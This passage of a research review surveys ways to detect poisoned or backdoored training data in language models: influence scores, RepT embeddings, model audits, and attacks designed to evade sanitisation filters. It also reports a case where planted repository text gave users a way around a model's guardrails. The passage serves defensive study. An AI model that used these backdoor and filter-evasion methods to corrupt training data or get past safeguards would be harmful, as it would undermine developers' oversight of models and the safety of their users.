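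WildGuard, the best safety classifier in the comparison, got 46 of its top 100 right. On another dataset, with 65 unsafe examples, it did slightly better than DABUF. But retraining Llama without DABUF's top 100 reduced the share of harmful test prompts it answered from 50% to 5%, compared with 15% for WildGuard's top 100. This could mean that influence picks out the most damaging examples, whether or not it finds the most unsafe ones. The evidence is thin, because the difference between 5% and 15% is only two of the 20 test prompts. On the first dataset, removing DABUF's top 100 lowered Llama's rate only from 93.3% to 86.7%, which is also a difference of two prompts.

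Pan and colleagues also compared gradients with embeddings. They labelled 150 biographies of female physicians "nurse" and added them to 10,000 unaltered biographies. Because the answers were short, DABUF started from the model's own biased answers to 50 prompts, without any verified examples. The top 100 biographies ranked by embeddings contained 33% of the false labels, and the top 100 ranked by gradients contained 41 to 45%. The embeddings came from a general-purpose text model that had not trained on the false labels, so they could represent what a biography was about but not what the poisoned model had learned from it.

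### Scores that change from run to run

Influence scores, like leave-one-out scores, vary from one training run to the next. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, therefore define influence by a statistical test. Imagine training many models with an example and many without it, and measuring each model's loss on the affected input. If the example matters, an observer should be able to guess from the loss which group a model belongs to. Let α be the share of models trained with the example that the observer gets wrong, and β the share of models trained without it. The influence is

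μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An observer who is wrong half the time gives μ = 0, and one who is wrong 10% of the time in each group gives μ = 2.56.

Training so many models would take too much computation, so f-INE uses the steps of a single training run, along with an auxiliary model to reduce noise. At 100 checkpoints, it compares the gradient on the affected input with the gradients of two random batches, one with the example and one without it. This gives two sets of 100 numbers, and μ measures how easy they are to tell apart. LESS averages across checkpoints, so it can miss an example whose effect is strong only occasionally.

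The test added 50 poisoned examples with a negative slant on Joe Biden to LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions with high-quality responses. The defender started from ten multiple-choice questions about him. f-INE placed more than 60% of the poisons in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS. Its scores also varied much less across three training runs. One poison that LESS missed was a story about Biden's childhood that ended by questioning the unity he preaches. f-INE ranked it in the top tenth.

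This is a clear improvement on LESS but still a poor filter. A defender who deleted the top fifth, around 210 examples, would remove about 30 poisons and 180 clean examples, and leave about 20 poisons. In the *PoisonForge* experiments, ten poisons were often enough to plant a different kind of bias. Panda and colleagues did not include embedding similarity in their comparison.

### Combining embeddings with gradients

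The group behind the 2024 study later developed a method that uses both. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, compute gradients with respect to the embeddings instead of the parameters. Such a gradient describes how the embedding would have to change to make the response more likely. Their method, RepT, represents each example by

*h*(*z*) = [*e*_last, *g*_first]

where *e*_last is the embedding of the last token of the prompt, and *g*_first is the gradient at the first token of the response. The two lists of numbers are joined end to end. The score of a training example is the cosine between its *h* and that of the affected input. RepT normally takes both parts from the layer whose embeddings differ most from those of the layer before. It stores 14 kilobytes per example, compared with 8 megabytes for a full LoRA gradient.

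They fine-tuned three models of seven or eight billion parameters on 5,000 examples, 5% of which were poisons. In one test the poisons were answers to harmful requests. In the other, the trigger "TY" at the start of a request made the model insert an insult into its answer. The table gives the share of poisons among the 250 highest-ranked examples. Because there were exactly 250 poisons, this is both precision and recall:

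| Method | Harmful answers | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 10–23% | 4–6% |
| DataInf | 3–12% | 5–6% |
| LESS | 24–29% | 5–8% |
| RepT | 97–99% | 99.7–99.9% |
| Random choice | 5% | 5% |

RepT also worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, where 98.5% of its 100 top-ranked examples were harmful and the computation took about five hours. It also found planted factual errors. In a set of 1,000 examples, 100 gave "Na" instead of "Ag" as the symbol for silver, or named Korea where the answer was Canada, and between 88% and 98% of RepT's top 100 contained the error. RepT can also score individual tokens, and in one example it identified "Na" as the source of the model's mistake.

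Gradient methods struggle partly because short responses tend to have larger gradients, so a dot product gives them higher scores whatever they contain. When the team normalised TracIn's gradients, the share of harmful examples in its top ten on Llama-2 rose from 3.5% to 63.5%. Hammoudeh and Lowd had found a similar benefit in image classifiers. The 2024 study did not normalise its gradients this way, so it probably understated how well influence methods can work.

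The dilution that Pan and colleagues describe is a more likely cause of the backdoor results than gradient length. The insult takes up only a few words in an otherwise normal answer, so most of the gradient has nothing to do with the backdoor. RepT looks only at the end of the prompt and the start of the response, and it was less accurate when it used all the tokens. Length can't explain the results, because LESS compares only the directions of gradients and still did little better than chance.

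### The case for influence

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work to state that influence functions outperform methods based on similar embeddings or gradients, but they do not test this themselves. They study toxic language in ordinary web text, with no planted poisons, and their first attempt to filter it out failed. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens, ranked the documents by their average influence on toxic completions, removed the top-ranked ones and retrained. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by a third but clearly made the model worse at predicting text.

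They then changed how they computed and used the scores. They approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC, as in the initial test, but subtracted each example's influence on harmless completions from its influence on toxic ones, so that common words would cancel out. They scored every token separately, selected at most 2% of them, and trained the model to avoid predicting those tokens.

For a 410-million-parameter model, the share of prompts with at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts fell from 57.5% to 8.5%. Much of this drop came from the penalty. Ignoring the selected tokens without penalizing them, which is closer to filtering, reduced the share to about 26%. Removing whole documents with a toxicity classifier reduced it to 33.4%. Better influence scores therefore beat an ordinary filter, but by a smaller margin than the 8.5% figure suggests.

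The two groups agree that standard influence functions work badly, but not on whether the remedy is a better estimate of influence or a different kind of score. Differences between their experiments could explain this disagreement.

The estimators have little in common. Li and colleagues used short or heavily simplified approximations on LoRA parameters and traced one answer at a time. Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC, thousands of example completions and separate scores for each token. Averaging over many completions should reduce noise, and the token scores address the dilution problem.

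The models also learned different things from the data. IF-GUIDE's main experiments trained small models from random parameters, so those models learned everything about toxic language from the examples under investigation. A seven-billion-parameter chatbot can already write a harmful answer, and a few fine-tuning examples only stop it from refusing. Many different examples could do that, so the gradients may not strongly connect a particular answer to a particular example.

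How success is defined may matter most. In the backdoor tests, the correct matches are the examples with the same trigger as the affected input, which are bound to resemble it. IF-GUIDE instead measures what happens after retraining. The *Δ-Influence* experiments showed that finding every poison and stopping the attack can be quite different goals. However, similarity also did well on a retraining test. When Li and colleagues used each method to choose training examples for recognising emotions and transforming sentences, the models trained on the embedding method's choices did best. On arithmetic problems, all the methods did about equally well.

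For a backdoor with a repeated trigger in a small fine-tuning set, the evidence clearly favours embeddings from the poisoned model itself. It is unknown whether IF-GUIDE's improved scores would work as well, because neither group compared them with RepT or the simpler embedding method on the same poisoned data.

### Finding the affected task first

All these methods start from an affected input or known bad examples. Localize-and-Detect, which Sun and colleagues published in October 2026, instead looks for the affected task. It compares the fine-tuned model with its base model and doesn't need the training data. Sun and colleagues designed it for poisoning in which the task itself is the trigger.

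The defender prepares a list of candidate tasks, 141 in the experiments, with up to 30 prompts each. The base model writes up to 64 tokens in response to each prompt, and both models then predict every token of that text. If *p* and *q* are the two models' probabilities for the next token, the difference between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*), with *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2

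KL is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and D is 0 if the two models give identical probabilities. The method averages D over each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

Clean fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions, so a high average does not prove poisoning. The method therefore samples 90 responses from each model for each of the three tasks. It looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses but in none of the base model's. For one model that learned to mention Guatemala in its poems, "guatemala" appeared in 87% of the responses.

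The method identified the correct task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models. Many of the models it missed had barely learned the planted behaviour. Among the 53 Llama models in which the attack succeeded at least 60% of the time, it identified the correct task for 45. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Searching all 141 tasks for repeated phrases, rather than only those on the shortlist, wrongly flagged 21 of the 30.

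Both steps can fail. When the clean fine-tuning data covered 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, changes from ordinary training pushed the poisoned task out of the top three, and the number of correct reports fell from 8 of 12 models to at most 2. Keeping the top ten tasks brought the number of correct reports back to 8 but took 3.3 times as much text generation. When the poisoned task was missing from the list of candidates, the method passed 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. It can also miss planted content that the base model already uses, such as the word "birds" in poems.

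Sun and colleagues also compared the two models' embeddings. This put the poisoned task in the top three for only 25 of 108 models, compared with 73 for next-token probabilities. The result shows that embeddings are not the best signal for every purpose, but it doesn't contradict the success of RepT, which compares examples within one model.

The output is a task and a suspicious phrase, not a list of poisoned examples. A developer who has the training data could search it for the phrase, or use the suspicious responses as the affected inputs that RepT needs. That combination seems promising, but none of these studies tested it.

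### Much lower shares of poison

The experiments made several things easier than they might be in practice:

| Method | What the defender starts with | Share of poison | What the poisons have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity (2024) | An affected input | 8% to over half | A trigger, or harmful answers |
| DABUF | Verified unsafe examples, or the model's own biased answers | 0.16–1.5% | A single source or type of false label |
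| f-INE | Ten questions on the affected topic | About 5% | A topic and a negative slant |
| RepT | An affected input | 5–10% | A trigger and an insult, harmful answers, or one false fact |
| Localize-and-Detect | The base model and a list that includes the affected task | 1–5% | A task and, usually, a repeated phrase |

Poisons that resemble one another are easier to find from a single affected input. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that real unsafe data would probably be more varied than theirs. In their tests, detection improved with more verified examples, presumably because these covered more kinds of unsafe conversation.

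Finding poison in pretraining data would be far harder. In the largest collection used by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents would be mixed with about 155 million clean ones. RepT's backdoor results imply that at most about one of 4,750 clean examples reached its top 250. If RepT wrongly flagged clean documents at that rate, it would flag about 33,000 of them along with the 250 poisoned ones, and its precision would fall from over 99% to under 1%. The true rate could be much lower, but a test with only 4,750 clean examples is too small to measure it. A large collection would also contain many more clean texts that resemble the affected input.

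RepT would also need changes, because it relies on the boundary between prompt and response, which an ordinary web page lacks. The text that planted a behaviour may look nothing like the conversation in which the behaviour appears. In the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, the most effective poisons were passages of technical prose, while the harmful output was a command.

Computation is less of an obstacle for these methods than for retraining. RepT took 0.37 hours for the 5,000-example set on a seven-billion-parameter model, so 155 million examples of the same length would take about 11,500 hours on one processor and 2.2 terabytes of storage. Pretraining documents are longer and would require more computation. IF-GUIDE took 7.5 hours per billion tokens to compute scores using a 160-million-parameter model in place of the larger one, or about 1,950 hours for the 260 billion tokens in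 that collection. Coalson and colleagues found that small substitute models worked well for toxic language, but did not test them on backdoors. They consider influence estimates still too computationally demanding for the largest commercial models and datasets.

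## Attackers who prepare for the filter

Nearly all the detection rates given so far come from tests in which the attacker did nothing to avoid the filter being tested. A filter measures something that usually accompanies poison, such as a wrong label, an odd embedding or a low data value, rather than the harm itself. An attacker who knows what the filter measures can look for poisons that do the harm without that sign, so high recall on known attacks may not carry over to new ones.

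### Poisons that each look ordinary

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five common filters on emails and film reviews. Two of the filters scored an example by how far it lay from the average of its class. The other three used its distance from its nearest neighbours, its loss, or how badly it fitted the data's main directions of variation. Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of every class.

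These filters stopped every existing attack tested, but attacks designed to evade them got through. With 3% poisoned data, those attacks raised a simple linear classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% on the emails and from 12% to 29% on the reviews.

The filters failed because they score examples one at a time, while an attacker chooses all the poisons together. A filter based on distance can miss a poison whose nearest neighbours are other poisons, because it is close to them. A filter based on loss can miss poisons because its model has already trained on them and may fit them well.

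Distance from the class average is harder to distort, but the filter has to allow for natural variation among clean examples. Suppose each example has *d* features, each with a variance of 1. A typical clean example lies about √*d* from the average, so the filter has to allow at least that distance. Poisons that make up a share ε of the data and stay within that limit can move the average by as much as ε√*d*. If ε is 3% and *d* is 10,000, that is 3 units, whereas clean examples typically vary by only 1 unit in any one direction. For this kind of reason, Koh and colleagues doubt that better outlier detection would solve the problem, since even a perfect model of the clean data would often leave an attacker room to shift the data's averages.

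The attacker had several advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The attack aimed to do general damage to a linear classifier, which is easier to analyse than an attack that plants a backdoor in a neural network. A person reading the poisoned examples might also have noticed something wrong. When the defender used a different loss function or training algorithm from the one the attacker expected, the loss filter prevented much of the damage, but the other filters did not improve.

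Many later defences try to limit the effect of poisons instead of identifying them. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) lists several, including ensembles, heavy random changes to the training pictures, and limits on the size of gradients. Koh and colleagues give a reason to expect such limits to help. If training directly minimised the number of mistakes, 3% poison could add only about 3 percentage points of error on the training data. Training instead minimises a loss that can grow without limit on a single example, so a few examples can have much more influence. A loss with an upper limit would reduce that influence, but it is harder to minimise, and an attacker might steer training towards a bad solution.

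They also argue that researchers should test every defence against attackers who know about it. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested FIT this way, and it lost only a little accuracy. Few of the filters described so far have been tested this way.

### When a trigger is just another feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that choosing better filters is not enough, because a model learns a trigger in the same way as any useful feature of a picture. Without some assumption about the data or the attack, nothing in the training set distinguishes a trigger from a useful feature.

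They demonstrate this by pasting pictures of hats onto cats in ImageNet and keeping the label "cat". Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the model towards "cat". A dataset could easily contain many cats in hats for innocent reasons. They also found a trigger in the unaltered dataset, where adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model classify it as "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* likewise reports patches that act as triggers in downloaded models that nobody had poisoned.

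Every filter depends on an assumption and can fail when that assumption is false. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisons and clean examples have different embeddings. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, but an attacker can use a large one, such as a hat. Some assume that poisons never improve accuracy on clean inputs, but correctly labelled poisons may. Partition ensembles assume that a model can do well using only features that occur in many examples, but some important features in real datasets are rare.

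Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(*k*) be a model's average confidence in the given label on examples with a certain feature, when *k* other examples with that feature are in the training set. The feature's strength is

s(*k*) = g(*k* + 1) − g(*k*)

which is the gain from one more such example. A successful backdoor must be strong for some *k*, because the model ignores the trigger when there are no poisons and obeys it when they are all present. If some natural feature is stronger, they argue, it would make a better backdoor than the planted one, so a defender has no reason to single out the planted one.

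That last step is open to doubt. An attacker only needs a backdoor that works, and a planted trigger can do harm even if a natural feature, such as a tennis ball, would have a stronger effect. The strongest feature in a clean dataset, such as a rare breed of dog that the model can learn from a few pictures, may also be worth keeping.

Their defence estimates the strength of every possible group of examples from one large set of models. They trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and fitted a regression for each picture *z*. The regression gives a weight w(*z*, *i*) for how much the presence of picture *i* in the training set raises the model's confidence on *z*. The strength of the feature shared by a group *G* is then approximately

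S(*G*) = average over *z* in *G* of [average w(*z*, *i*) for *i* in *G* − average w(*z*, *j*) for *j* outside *G*]

S is large when the members of a group support one another much more than other pictures support them. If the trigger is the strongest feature and the regressions are accurate enough, then among all groups with as many pictures as there are poisons, the one with the largest S is the set of poisons. Finding that group exactly would take far too long, and the defender doesn't know its size. The team therefore ran 1,000 quick, approximate searches for each of several sizes, scored each picture by how often it appeared in the results, and usually removed the top 10%.

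The table shows accuracy on pictures with the trigger for the eight backdoors tested. This accuracy should return to about 86% if the defence works. ISPL is an earlier method that assumes poisons do not improve accuracy on clean inputs.

| Backdoor | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed labels (four versions) | 11–50% | 11–49% | 13–78% | 85–86% | 83–85% |
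| Correct labels, pictures made harder to recognise (two) | 42–76% | 51–83% | 85–86% | 86% | 84–85% |
| Correct labels, trigger only (two) | 52–72% | 57–73% | 72–83% | 71–82% | 84–85% |

The new strongest-feature defence was the only one that worked in all eight tests. But ISPL did slightly better in six of them and clearly failed in only one. The strongest-feature defence also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

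In one of the eight tests, the assumption was false at first. Poisons made up 5% of the data, and half of them were enough for the backdoor to work fully. In models trained on random halves of the data, adding one more poison therefore didn't strengthen the backdoor, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training each model on 30% of the data solved the problem. The team found the cause by examining how the backdoor's strength changed with the number of poisons, which a defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't do. Trying several subset sizes would mean training another 100,000 models for each size. If fine-tuning on the full data takes 20 GPU-hours, as in the illustrative run, 100,000 runs on half the data would take a million GPU-hours.

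### Scores that a seller can raise

Sellers in data markets have a reason to manipulate scores even if they don't want to harm a model. If a developer pays for training data according to its measured influence or value, a seller earns more by raising the score. Research on this problem is relevant to any defender who keeps high-scoring data and discards the rest.

*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studies a market in which a developer periodically updates a model and pays for the 100 most influential training examples for each validation input. A dishonest seller supplies about 1% of the data in most of the tests and is limited to small changes to real examples. The seller can't see the other training data or the model's parameters, but either knows what kind of data the developer uses or can query the previous model.

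Wang and colleagues exploited a general tendency of attribution methods to rate unusual examples as influential. Altering the data raised the seller's share of the payments to between 185% and 644% of what the unaltered data would have earned. The largest increase, from 1.0% to 6.3% of all payments, came with influence functions on handwritten digits. Data Shapley and TRAK were also vulnerable. Random changes of the same size had little effect in most cases.

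*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) assumes a weaker attacker, who changes only their own data and doesn't know exactly how the market computes its scores. An example's memorisation score is the probability that a model predicts its label after training on it, minus the probability that the model does so after training without it. On CIFAR-10, unaltered pictures had an average score of 0.23 with one type of network. Ten altered pictures scored 0.43 higher on average, while a thousand scored only 0.09 higher, perhaps because they helped the model to predict one another. The model's test accuracy hardly changed, so routine testing would not have exposed the seller. A person would have noticed that the altered pictures looked strange, but Do and colleagues argue that nobody can inspect a large dataset by hand.

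They also prove a link between this weakness and accuracy. Roughly, if a training method is very accurate, some possible examples will have high memorisation scores unless the method formally limits how much any one example can change the model.

The attacker may also be the party that trains the model and computes the scores. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, kept the data fixed and looked for a different model, about as accurate as the honest one, that would give a chosen picture the highest influence. They succeeded for 64 to 88% of the pictures they tried on three datasets, and accuracy fell by at most 3%. This is possible because many models can be equally accurate while relying on different examples. However, Yadav and colleagues prove that some examples can't be given the highest influence by any model of the simple type they used.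 They suggest requiring cryptographic proof of honest training, which would matter to a defender who pays someone else to score the data.

None of these studies tested whether an example with an inflated score could also carry a backdoor, but they do show that a high score is poor evidence that an example is clean. The memorisation score is especially poor evidence, because a mislabelled picture can score highly without any manipulation, since a model will usually give the wrong label only if it has trained on that picture. Inflating a poison's influence on the attacked input would only make the poison easier to detect with FIT, which looks for unusually strong influence. Distance-based scores can be manipulated too, as Just and colleagues acknowledge for LAVA.

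### Evidence from outside the examples

*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) found, in tests on one small language model, that training data could pass strict content filtering and still give the model an unwanted preference. Defenders may therefore need information beyond the content of the examples to identify poison.

Knowing where each example came from and when it arrived can help a developer find poisons. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. With such records, a developer who finds one poison can check everything else from the same supplier. Koh and colleagues describe a 2008 method that uses timing. It assumes that, in data collected over a long period, an attack should appear only in short intervals.

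Records of where data came from do not show that it is clean. A reliable supplier may suffer a breach, and much of the web has no known author. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the model DeepSeek R1 trained on. The text gave users a way around the model's safety guardrails. A record of origin would have led investigators back to the repositories afterwards, but would not necessarily have made anyone suspicious beforehand.

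Developers should also protect the filter. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional attack, set in 2028, intelligence officers break into an AI company, learn what its filters let through, and then plant poison. Secrecy is only a partial defence, though, because most of the attacks in the 2018 experiments still worked when the attacker was wrong about details of the model.

If another model wrote the training data, the developer can test that model directly for unwanted traits. Gisler and colleagues suggest doing this and tracking the data's provenance, but they tested neither. The developer needs good records to know which model to test, and the test could miss a backdoor if nobody tries the trigger.

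Auditing the trained model does not depend on what the poisons look like, because the planted behaviour has to appear at some point for the attack to be useful. Localize-and-Detect, by Sun and colleagues, is an audit of this kind. However, an audit that searches for triggers can give false alarms, because models trained on clean data have natural triggers, such as patches that change the model's answer even though nobody planted them.

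No single check is reliable, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining data audits and model audits with secure infrastructure and monitoring of the model in use. How much this helps depends on whether the checks fail independently. Suppose three checks on the training data each flag 80% of poisons and 5% of clean examples. If their errors are independent, a rule that requires flags from at least two checks catches 89.6% of poisons and wrongly flags only 0.7% of clean examples. With 50 poisons among 50,000 examples, precision rises from 1.6% for one check to 11% for this rule.

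If all three checks miss the same poisons, combining them doesn't improve recall. This is likely when they use the same embeddings, and an attacker who knows about all three will look for poisons that pass them all. TraceGuard's combined features, for instance, failed together against one attack when the CLIP model changed slightly. A content filter, a record of origin and an audit of the trained model have less in common, so one evasion is less likely to defeat all of them. Banerjee and Aarne propose testing this through government-led exercises in which private security companies try to poison the most advanced models.
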